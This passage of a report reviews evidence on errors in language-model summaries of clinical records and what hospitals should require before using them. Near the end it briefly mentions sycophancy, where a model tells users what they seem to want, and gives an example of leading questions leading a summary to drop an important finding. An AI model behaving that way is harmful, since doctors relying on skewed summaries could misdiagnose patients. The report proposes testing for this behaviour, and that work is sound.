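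A larger reader study comes from the University of California San Francisco. When doctors order a scan, they write a short indication giving the reason for it and the relevant history. Serapio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models* that these indications are often incomplete. They had models write indications from the patient's record, and 20 radiologists judged the results. The radiologists rated indications from the best commercial model and the best open model as more comprehensive and factual than the doctors' own, according to the Sohn Lab research group's summary, *Large Language Models Improve Clinical History Summarization for Radiology*.

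This is good evidence that models can find useful history in a long record, but the human writing they were compared with set a low standard. A busy doctor typing a few words on an order form isn't trying to write a full summary, whereas a radiologist writing an impression has just studied the images.

Choosing the wrong measure can also make new results look better than they are. The ASCO Post's *Large Language Models May Generate Concise, Coherent Pathology Summaries, Reducing Physician Burden* reports that most of the six models tested wrote summaries of cancer pathology reports that were more similar to the originals than physicians' summaries were. Similarity to the source is a poor measure of a summary, because a copy of the whole report would score highest and a model that only reworded it would also score well. Human raters also found the models' summaries more complete, which is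 stronger evidence but doesn't show that the models left out unimportant details.

A hospital can't tell from any of these three results whether a newer general-purpose model would beat a specialised summariser. In the studies discussed here, GPT-4.1 is the newest general-purpose model compared with a specialised one on finished clinical summaries, and it did much worse on conciseness. The benchmark by Baumgärtel and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but tested them on published abstracts. Researchers have compared GPT-5-mini with OmitEHR, a specially trained model, on real hospital records, but only at finding the important facts, not at writing summaries.

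*Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* tested how well models could assign the right billing codes to radiology reports. This gives a hint of how they might compare at summarising, although the study did not test summaries. The F1 scores combine precision and recall for the codes.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, with examples | 0.58 |
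| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.58 |
| Five fine-tuned models combined | 0.70 |

GPT-5 was almost useless without examples, presumably because it couldn't infer how the codes should be used. Examples closed about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and the fine-tuned models. What to leave out of an impression also depends partly on local habits that a model can't infer. If the two tasks are alike in this respect, a newer general-purpose model with good local examples would come close to a specialised summariser, but might not match it.

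## How often do the summaries contain errors or omissions that could harm patients?

Summaries by language models often contain errors, but the doctors who review them think few of these errors are dangerous. In one study of emergency visits, two-thirds of GPT-4's summaries had at least one error, but only three of the 122 errors seemed capable of causing permanent harm. These ratings estimate the harm a summary could cause if nobody corrected it, and there is far less evidence about what actually happens to patients.

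### Four ways a summary can fail

Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner has a head CT scan after a fall. The radiologist describes a thin bright line on the left side of the brain that may be a small bleed. The radiologist also notes a thickened sinus lining and slight age-related brain shrinkage, and finds no fracture. A summary of this report could fail the patient in four ways.

| Failure | What the summary does | What could follow |
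|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Mentions a neurology appointment that nobody arranged | Nobody books one |
| Omission | Leaves out the bright line | He keeps taking the blood thinner |
| Changed certainty | Reports a small bleed as a fact | Doctors stop the drug without a second scan |
| Burial | Lists the possible bleed eighth of ten items | A hurried doctor doesn't read that far |

A reviewer can find hallucinations, omissions and changes in certainty by comparing the summary with its source. Buried findings, which are in the summary but easy to miss, are harder to count because whether they are missed depends on the reader as well as the text. For example, a check for missing facts would not flag a possible bleed that the summary mentions but buries.

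### Errors in emergency department summaries

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, looked for errors in GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's summaries of the San Francisco emergency notes described earlier. They randomly chose 100 visits after which the patient went home. They instructed the models not to add information that was missing from the note. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary, and a senior colleague helped settle disagreements.

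The researchers divided false statements into two types. They called a statement an inaccuracy if the note contained the correct information and the model got it wrong, and a "hallucination" if the note didn't cover the subject at all.

| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors of any kind | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
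| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |

The rate of hallucination is somewhat inflated. The university had removed identifying details from the notes, and sometimes medical details too. In 15 of its 48 hallucinations, GPT-4 was filling these gaps. Others were standard advice, such as when to come back to the emergency department, which often suited the patient but wasn't in the note. If we ignore both kinds of hallucination, 47% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors.

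More seriously, in 11 cases GPT-4 gave details of specialist appointments that nobody had arranged, including one with both rheumatology and neurology. A family doctor who reads this might assume a referral is already under way.

The 64 omissions ranged from trivial to serious. GPT-4 most often left out scan results and abnormal examination findings, such as a cut or a heart murmur. One summary didn't mention a concern about a paracetamol overdose, and another left out a report of a suspicious injury. But one reviewer who noted that a drug test had been left out said it wasn't very relevant. The reviewers initially agreed less often about omissions than about the other errors, presumably because doctors differ on what belongs in a summary.

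A senior emergency physician then scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Only three errors scored 4, the threshold for permanent harm, or higher:

- GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine (6).
- It left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for strokes (4).
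- It left out the measured pressure inside a patient's eye (4).

The migraine error occurred where the university had redacted the diagnosis, so it might not have happened with the original note. But real notes also have gaps, and a model that guesses at redacted text could guess at those too.

A low average harm score can also hide a serious error if most other errors are harmless. The department had about 17,000 eligible visits a year, so if one summary in 100 contained an error that could cause permanent injury, there would be about 170 such summaries a year before anyone corrected them. The study can't estimate such a rate precisely because it had only 100 summaries and one physician scoring harm. It also had no doctor-written summaries for comparison.

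### Counting errors sentence by sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report error rates that look much lower. They are all affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company whose product writes clinical notes, so they have an interest in the result. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, each using GPT-4 to write notes from the same 25 simulated consultations with family doctors, which produced 450 notes.

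Fifty doctors helped check the notes. Two of them compared every sentence of each note with the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find relevant omissions. A clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
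|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The 1.47% rate is a share of sentences and the 42% from San Francisco is a share of summaries, so the two don't conflict. The notes averaged 29 sentences each. If every hallucination had been in a different note, 191 of the 450 notes would have had one, which is also 42%. The true share is probably lower, because some notes probably had several.

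A given hallucination was more likely to be major than a given omission, which is why Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so a doctor who only checked the notes for false statements would have missed most of the major errors.

The researchers also graded the harm that major errors could cause, using a five-step scale inspired by the certification of medical devices. The scale runs from minor to catastrophic and accounts for how many patients an error could affect. For example, the death of one patient is graded as major, and the deaths of several as catastrophic.

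The number of major errors varied greatly with the method used to write the notes. The table shows the counts in 25 notes for four of the experiments.

| Method | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 |
| Structured prompt with stricter rules on style and content | 1 | 10 |
| Fixed data fields with similar rules | 2 | 0 |
| List of facts extracted first, then the note | 25 | 47 |

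The last result is a reason for caution about extract-then-write systems, which are meant to make summaries more reliable. However, GPT-4 had to list the facts without a doctor's checklist, which the heart failure system by Verma and colleagues used. This experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, so the overall rate includes errors from a method that hospitals would be unlikely to choose.

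Asgari and colleagues report that their best methods made fewer errors than human note-takers, who averaged one error and four omissions per note in an earlier study by another group. This comparison is weak because the two groups may have counted errors differently. The company also refined its prompts on the same 25 consultations it used to score them, so the prompts might perform less well on new consultations.

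In both studies, hallucinations were most common in or around the plan, the part of a note that sets out what should happen next. A reader may act on that part without checking it. In Asgari and colleagues' data, 30% of the hallucinations were negations, many of which contradicted what the doctor or patient had said.

### Errors in specialised summarisers

Fine-tuning doesn't remove these errors. The stroke study mentioned earlier, *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, used German reports on thrombectomy, the removal of clots from brain arteries. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin fine-tuned seven models on 1,900 reports and tested them on 100 others. Radiologists checked only the four models with the best automatic scores and found hallucination rates of 23–25%.

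The most common hallucination put the reopened artery on the wrong side of the brain. The paper gives its share as 45%, but the total behind that figure seems to count summaries with two hallucinations more than once. In the paper's counts for each type, this error makes up 51 of 100 hallucinations. Another 35 named the wrong artery or the wrong part of one. The findings usually give the side and the artery, so Williams and colleagues would have called many of these errors inaccuracies rather than hallucinations. The rates from the two studies therefore aren't comparable.

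Omissions were worse. In 53 of the test reports, the findings contained further important information, such as a complication of the procedure. Each of the four models mentioned it in only 25–38% of these reports, and the best one got it completely right in ten of the 53.

One printed case combines an omission with a hallucination. The patient bled during a thrombectomy, although the bleeding stopped by itself. All the models' summaries omitted the bleeding and stated that there had been no complication, probably because most thrombectomies go smoothly and that statement was common in the training data. PEGASUS made a similar error when it described abnormal chest X-rays as normal.

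These models had at most nine billion parameters, and the researchers stored them in a compressed form that can make them less accurate. Some of the radiologists' impressions used for training were also incomplete. LLM-RadSum, which was trained on about 500 times as many reports, wrote impressions that doctors mostly considered safe to sign unedited. The Berlin study didn't test a general-purpose model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made these errors more or less common.

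### When "possible" disappears

A summary can keep a finding and still mislead by changing how certain it sounds. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a test for this from 1,200 hospital documents, including radiology findings, impressions and hospital courses. Their software found 9,184 phrases that link a medical condition to one of five levels of certainty: definitely absent, probable, possible, undetermined, or something to check for.

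Three general-purpose models then summarised the documents for a clinician taking over the patient's care. The plain prompt only described the task, while the guarded prompt also told the model to stick to the source and not to present tentative statements as definite.

| Model | Prompt | Conditions kept | Same certainty (of those kept) | Made definite (of those kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 55% | 43% | 42% |
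| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Guarded | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Guarded | 62% | 63% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Plain | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Guarded | 59% | 56% | 29% |

With the plain prompt, all three models preserved the original certainty less than half the time. When they changed it, they usually dropped the cautious word, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". They rarely made a statement more cautious than the source. They did even worse when rewriting the same documents for patients.

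The models can recognise the difference when asked. Gemini identified the right level for 78% of a sample of 500 phrases, and did worst on "possible". Similarly, GPT-4o rated importance sensibly, but its summaries didn't consistently reflect those ratings. Both models seem to have the relevant knowledge but don't always apply it when they write.

The percentages are approximate, because only 82% of the software's phrases were correct in a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand. More than a third of the phrases described something as definitely absent, so the figures for uncertain findings could be better or worse than the averages. BERTScore was around 0.82 in every condition and did not reveal the problem. Du and colleagues have not yet tested whether the lost caution changes what doctors do.

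### Small words in summaries for patients

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) replaced words in 300 CT and MRI impressions (for example, "mild" with "severe") and had six models summarise the original and altered versions for patients. A faithful summary should change when the report does. GPT-5 compared the summaries and listed the changes it found. The table shows how often the summary did not reflect a replaced word.

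| Type of word | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 24% | 27% |
| Confidence, such as "cannot exclude" | 22% | 20% |
| Description, such as "mild" or "substantial" | 21% | 24% |
| Disease | 8% | 12% |

Summaries kept mentions of diseases much more reliably than the words that qualify them. GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to reflect a change to the word "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases. A patient who reads "nodule" instead of "suspicious nodule" has less reason to attend the next scan.

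Some of these losses may be sensible simplification, since few patients need to know which segment of the liver contains a cyst. Others may be changes that GPT-5 missed. The researchers also made some deliberately unrealistic replacements, such as swapping a blood clot for a collapsed lung. The general pattern was the same with a second language model as judge, so the ranking in the table is more reliable than the exact percentages.

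GPT-5-mini, the best of the six, added unsupported content to 28–30% of its summaries of the reworded reports. Of 100 hallucinations in a sample of its summaries checked by two radiologists, 45 were recommendations for follow-up and only two were invented diseases. GPT-4 also invented follow-up in the emergency summaries, so the problem seems to have persisted through at least one generation of models. But what counts as a hallucination is partly a matter of opinion, and the two radiologists' agreement on it was only 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

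### A tool inside the hospital record

Most of these tests gave the model a single document, but tools built into hospital record systems must first select from a patient's many notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues of one such tool, Epic's IP Insights, at a group of seven hospitals. The researchers collected 706 summaries and built a program that splits each into single statements and checks them for hallucinations.

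The program flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary. The article goes too far in calling these statements fabricated, because a program flagged them and the researchers had compared its final version with physicians' judgements on only five summaries. The two agreed on 97% of 295 statements. If the other 3% were all false alarms and the same rate applied everywhere, just under 9% of statements would still be real hallucinations, or about five per summary. The article doesn't break the flagged statements down by severity.

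The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, and a fact that appears only in the unused notes can't get into the summary. Using so few may be reasonable, because hospital notes repeat one another a great deal and many are irrelevant to the current problem. An earlier Epic tool at the University of California San Diego had a similar restriction. According to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, it read only certain kinds of notes and could handle at most 8,192 tokens, including the summary.

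The summaries were also inconsistent. When the tool summarised a case again, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 38% of 385 pairs. Unless the records had changed between versions, what a doctor learns about a patient depends partly on which version they see.

### Rated harm and observed harm

Doctors' own summaries are far from safe by the same kind of rating. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study at five London hospital sites that compared 645 discharge summaries by GPT-4o mini with 649 by clinicians. Clinicians helped design the prompt. Practising physicians checked the summaries against the full records and scored them for potential harm.

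| Summaries scoring 3 or higher for potential harm | GPT-4o mini | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| From missing or incorrect information | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| From requested actions and plans after discharge | 26.8% | 51.5% |

This is good evidence that a small general-purpose model can write safer-looking discharge summaries than busy clinicians do, but it doesn't show that the summaries are safe, since about a quarter of them still reached the researchers' threshold. The patients also had a median stay of only three days, and longer stays are harder to summarise. Although the article calls the study a trial, the reviewers worked from old records, so no patient's care depended on GPT-4o mini's summaries.

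Ratings of potential harm may be too high because they assume that nobody corrects the error, or too low because a rater who has just read the record knows what the summary should say and may not see how easily it could mislead someone else. Raters also disagree, as they did about harm at Moffitt. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that engineers use to rank the ways a system can fail, to make such judgements more systematic, though even a better ranking of risks would not show how many patients come to harm.

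How often errors could harm patients depends partly on whether doctors notice them, and a study at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests they miss some. Residents (doctors in training) edited hospital course summaries for 100 admissions, some drafted by physicians and others by a tool in the record system. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents changed a smaller share of the tool's text, but that senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the versions that had started with the tool. The study, *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), concludes that the tool's drafts were at least as complete and concise as the physicians' but contained more hallucinations. It notes that artificial time limits may have influenced the results.

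Stanford has tested summaries in live use, which comes closer to observing harm. Eleven physicians began using a Stanford-built tool to draft discharge summaries in August 2025. They reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and generally rated the summaries as low risk, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. In a TechTarget article, Hughes quotes the researchers, who think such tools "may be deployed safely in clinical settings" with appropriate safeguards.

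These are still ratings, and eleven physicians in a short pilot are unlikely to see a serious but rare error. Observing harm directly would require following patients after discharge and working out whether the summary caused any bad outcomes. That is difficult because their later doctors also rely on test results, other letters and what the patient tells them.

### Is it safer to include too much?

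The strongest defence of long summaries is that a buried fact is still there. A doctor who reads carefully or comes back later can find it, whereas an omitted fact is gone unless someone opens the full record. Critics reply that a hurried doctor won't find it either way. Simple arithmetic shows what this dispute depends on. If *o* is the chance that a summary omits an important fact, and *b* is the chance that the reader overlooks the fact when it is included, then:

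chance that the reader misses it = *o* + (1 − *o*) × *b*

A longer summary is safer only if the drop in omitted facts is larger than the rise in facts that readers overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short summary omits a given fact 6% of the time, and readers overlook it 1% of the time when it is included. A longer summary omits it only 2% of the time, but readers overlook it 5% of the time when it is included. Both summaries leave the reader unaware of the fact in about 7% of cases.

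The studies here provide a lot of information about *o* but almost none about *b*. None of them gave doctors a long and a short summary of the same case and measured what they missed or how long they took to decide. The heart failure pilot by Verma and colleagues measured accuracy and speed, but only compared having a summary with having none. It is plausible that long summaries cause doctors to miss findings, but these studies neither confirm nor refute it.

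Better automatic checks for omissions won't help with this. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) presents a check in which clinicians list the key facts of a case in advance and several language models vote on whether a summary includes them. This is a sensible way to estimate *o*, but a summary would pass even if the key facts didn't appear until its tenth paragraph.

Some evidence supports the other half of the argument, that condensing leads to omissions. GPT-4o's hospital courses at the Dutch university hospital were shorter than the physicians' and scored lower for completeness. Mehri and colleagues report that both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of GPT-4o's. The Berlin models, which had learned to write short impressions, usually left out complications.

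Yet a shorter summary doesn't have to omit more. GPT-4's emergency summaries were about a third shorter than GPT-3.5's, and slightly fewer of them had an omission. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, prompting GPT-4 to be "ultra-concise" but to include every important negative finding reduced major omissions from 24 to ten. A better model or prompt can evidently improve the choice of content enough to offset the shorter length.

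Longer summaries also have a drawback that the formula leaves out, because each extra statement could be wrong and someone has to check it. If about one statement in nine is unsupported, as in the program's results for the Epic tool, a summary of 60 statements contains about seven of these and a summary of 30 contains about three or four. The extra errors may well be minor, but a doctor can't know that without checking them.

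Whether it is worse to omit a fact or to bury it probably depends on the document. An impression appears in the same report as the findings, so a doctor who suspects that something is missing can check the findings a few lines above. This makes a short impression less risky than it sounds. A family doctor who receives a discharge summary may not have access to the hospital's notes, so a fact left out of the summary may never reach them.

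## What should a hospital require before using an unspecialised model for documentation?

A hospital should test a general-purpose model on its own documents before staff rely on it, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Doctors also have to review each draft, but they are better at spotting false statements than omissions. Some countries require some of these checks by law, but a regulator's approval doesn't show that a summary suits a particular hospital's readers.

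### Already in routine use

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. It runs inside the hospital's record system and uses Qwen3-235B, an open general-purpose model. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it. Just over a quarter of these (3,954) began with a request for a summary, the second most common opening after specific questions about the record.

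During the pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 responses (5.8%). Afterwards, users rated fewer than 1% of responses, and 100 of their 190 ratings were negative. A missing rating might mean that the response was good enough, that the user was busy, or that the user hadn't noticed an error. Griot and colleagues therefore doubt that a hospital can supervise such a system through voluntary ratings, and suggest checking random samples of conversations.

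The pilot also revealed a problem with the hospital's software, which had not indexed pathology reports correctly. One physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports. For each question, the assistant receives at most 20 of the hospital's own documents on the patient, totalling no more than 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words. As with Epic's tools, the assistant misses any facts in the remaining documents, so a hospital has to test the whole system, including the software that picks the documents.

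Saint-Luc at least knows which model its staff use. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56 of 126 professionals at a large Romanian hospital said they used AI tools for documentation at least weekly. Most of them used ChatGPT, and 70% used AI tools for discharge summaries. People who use these tools may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the 56 weekly users are still 18% of the 315 people invited.

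### Four ways to get a summariser

In the editorial on LLM-RadSum, the specialised radiology model, Merel Huisman asks whether hospitals should adapt a model to their own reports, use the latest general-purpose models with privacy protections, work with start-ups, or wait for large vendors to build suitable tools into their products (quoted in Carey). The table compares these four options.

| Route | Training data | Upkeep | Privacy | Use in another department |
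|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a local model | Thousands of local reports or more | The hospital retrains and retests | Records can stay on site | May need new training |
| General-purpose model with privacy controls | None, but a few local examples help | The hospital retests after each change of model or prompt | On-site hosting or an approved contract | Same model, with a new prompt and test |
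| Start-up | Possibly years of local reports | The company maintains it, the hospital tests it | The company may handle patient data | Depends on the company's training data |
| Wait for the record-system vendor | Usually none from the hospital | The vendor decides when to update | Often an extension of an existing contract | Same tool, with limited adjustment |

A department with many past reports it is happy with doesn't have to use a large model for fine-tuning. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a proposal to fine-tune OPT-350M, a tiny model by current standards, on a hospital's own data using low-rank adaptation. The hospital then has to maintain the model, and a version that works well for one department may do badly in another.

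A general-purpose model is easier to start with and can serve many departments, but privacy is the main difficulty. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *Using LLMs in radiology*, only academic or enterprise users with approved contracts can enter patient data into models like GPT-4 without breaking US health privacy law. Saint-Luc avoided sending data out by running an open model on its own server, which cost $400,000. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model on hardware costing under $50,000. A hospital that hosts a model on site still has to protect the data by securing the server and the software around it.

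Start-ups can train a model for a hospital. TechTarget describes commercial models tuned to how each radiologist words reports, much like Rad AI's model at Moffitt. This requires enough reports from each radiologist, so a new radiologist may have to wait for a well-tuned version.

A hospital that waits for its vendor to supply a built-in tool will still need to prepare it for local use. Before NYU Langone tested the summary tool in its Epic record system, a team of seven spent six weeks refining the prompt and settings. Waiting is also risky if staff are already pasting records into public chatbots. A hospital that waits should at least tell staff which tools they may use and what information they may enter.

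A hospital can combine these routes. It could use a general-purpose model for hospital-course summaries, where doctors have liked GPT-4's drafts, and a specialised summariser for radiology impressions. Saint-Luc's server is also powerful enough to fine-tune small and medium-sized models.

### What a reviewing doctor can and cannot catch

A doctor who reads a draft can see every statement the model has added. If it mentions an operation the patient never had, someone who knows the patient will probably object. An omission, such as a missing allergy, is harder to notice. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, points out that finding an omission means recognising what isn't there. A doctor who doesn't remember the missing fact has to reread the source, which takes up the time the summary was supposed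 to save.

Review still prevents a good deal of harm. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) shows why the choice of reviewer matters. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. When six physicians used the draft containing that statement to write a discharge note, five removed the invented treatment and the least experienced left it in.

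The six omissions were less worrying. When the same physicians wrote notes on those cases without the model, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item. This suggests that many of the missing facts were unimportant, although doctors and the model may also overlook the same important things.

Review takes time, too. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 notes a day would spend an hour and a half editing. The general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) had to check and adjust nearly every summary. One kept making his own notes because he couldn't rely on the software.

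Reviewers were short of time in the NYU Langone experiment described earlier. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, gave residents ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each hospital course. The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the tool's drafts and 44.8% in the physicians'. Small and colleagues take the smaller share of changes as a sign that the tool's drafts were better.

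That conclusion is only partly convincing. The percentage depends on length, and the tool's drafts were longer, at 282 words against 226. The average number of characters changed was 617 for the tool's drafts and 782 for the physicians', a difference that could be chance. Residents may also have left errors alone because the text read well. Senior physicians then made 200 comparisons of the edited versions:

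- in 52, the version that began with the tool had more false statements;
- in 19, the version that began with a physician had more;
- in 129, there was no difference.

The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that went against the tool. Three minutes of editing was evidently not enough to remove all the extra errors. Some came from having GPT-3.5 summarise the notes and GPT-4 then summarise those summaries, a workaround that often muddled the order of events and that newer models don't need.

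Doctors may also trust a machine too much even when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, so experience gave only partial protection. The radiologists were interpreting images, and the size of the effect may be quite different for summaries.

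Trust seems to affect how much people check written drafts as well. The Romanian users said they checked 70% of outputs line by line on average, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. Almost two-thirds had seen an error that could have affected a patient's care. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how carefully they check.

A hospital can make review easier by requiring a link from each statement to its source. Epic has since added such links to its tool. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) recommends that summaries identify their source documents and dates, separate documented facts from the model's interpretation, and let doctors verify high-risk items. Links help a doctor check what a summary says, but they don't reveal what is missing. To catch omissions, the hospital could add a fixed list of items, such as allergies,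 blood thinners and pending results, for the doctor to confirm separately.

### The rules in December 2026

The same summariser can face quite different rules in the United States, England and the European Union.

In the United States, the main question is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software for health professionals is exempt. It must meet four conditions:

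- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from an ECG;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports a professional's decision without replacing their judgement;
- it lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The guidance covers software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings, which may include a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on this software if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft, but it does intend to oversee software that also analyses the image. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device.

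A US hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has examined a summariser before it goes on sale. According to the University of Maryland School of Medicine, Goodman and colleagues argued in a 2024 JAMA commentary that an earlier version of the guidance, published two months before ChatGPT, gave developers an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding device regulation. The 2026 version is clearer about radiology summaries, but it still relies on the professional to catch errors.

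In England, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is stricter. It covers tools that turn consultations into notes and letters. Software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the transcript probably is. The guidance tells organisations to:

- appoint a clinical safety officer and prepare a safety case and a log of hazards;
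- assess the effects on data protection;
- make sure users review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them;
- audit the notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer;
- limit pilots to four months, without using them to avoid the other requirements.

Suppliers on the national register need at least Class 1 registration with the UK's device regulator. NHS England checks only that suppliers have completed the paperwork and does not endorse their products. If a patient is harmed, the NHS organisation may be liable even though someone else made the software.

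NHS England also published guidance on patient information in April 2026. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that patients needn't give explicit consent to the use of ambient scribes in their own care, but organisations must be open about using them. Neither document is mainly about tools that summarise existing records without recording a consultation. But the device guidance is based on what software is for and how much it processes the text, so the same reasoning would probably apply to these tools.

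In the European Union, a hospital that builds its own system may be able to use it as an in-house medical device under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation. Saint-Luc took this route and notified the Belgian medicines agency. Griot and colleagues place its assistant in class IIa, a middle risk category. A hospital that takes this route still has to meet the relevant requirements for safety, performance and quality management, and comply with data protection law.

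The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Saint-Luc has already prepared for them by documenting the assistant's limitations, recording model versions and training users. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't govern a doctor's informal use of a public chatbot. Data protection law, professional standards and the hospital's own policy cover that use.

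### What to test besides accuracy

Goodman and colleagues found no comprehensive standards for summaries by language models, only general agreement that summaries should be accurate and concise. EHRIntelligence reports that they recommend testing for small but clinically important errors and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They also want clinical tests that measure harms and benefits before these tools become widely available.

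A summary can mislead without containing a false statement, so a hospital should check more than accuracy. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of the evidence that a patient has heart failure. The model lists breathlessness and swollen ankles, which are both in the record, but leaves out a normal heart ultrasound, and the doctor may reach the wrong diagnosis. A hospital can test for this by asking about the same patient in neutral and leading ways and checking whether important facts disappear.

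The evidence on summaries suggests five measures for a local acceptance test.

| Measure | How to check it | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | Calculate it for the model's summaries and for local clinicians' | The model's summaries are much longer than the clinicians', or some are suspiciously short |
| Omitted critical findings | A clinician lists the critical facts before seeing the summary | Any missing fact that could change treatment |
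| Unsupported statements | A reviewer compares every statement with the source | Invented appointments or treatments, or "possible" turned into "definite" |
| Side-of-body errors | A reviewer checks every left, right and spinal level | Any wrong side or level |
| Readers' ratings | The people who will use the summaries rate them without knowing who wrote them | Readers can't find the main point or would prefer the current summaries |

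Listing the critical facts first is the most important part of the procedure. A reviewer who reads the summary before the source may accept the model's choice of facts without noticing. The list also lets the hospital record where each one appears in the summary and check whether the model tends to put the main finding near the end.

The readers should include people outside the department that writes the summaries, such as family doctors as well as hospital doctors for a discharge summary. They could rate summaries on the four qualities that Small and colleagues defined for hospital courses: complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation (invented or wrong statements). When three physicians applied the first three qualities to 24 hospital courses, their averaged ratings had good reliability (0.76 to 0.83). In the main experiment, pairs of raters gave exactly the same answer only 26%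 to 47% of the time, so a hospital shouldn't rely on one reader per summary.

The hospital should run the same checks on some of its own doctors' summaries, because otherwise it can't tell whether the model would make documentation safer or more dangerous. The test cases should be a random sample that includes long and complicated stays, since a demonstration with tidy records is weak evidence of how the model handles those stays.

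### How many summaries to check

Suppose the hospital wants to be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of summaries contain a critical error, meaning one that could seriously harm a patient if nobody corrected it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no critical errors in *n* randomly chosen summaries is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, this chance should be at most 5% when *p* is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

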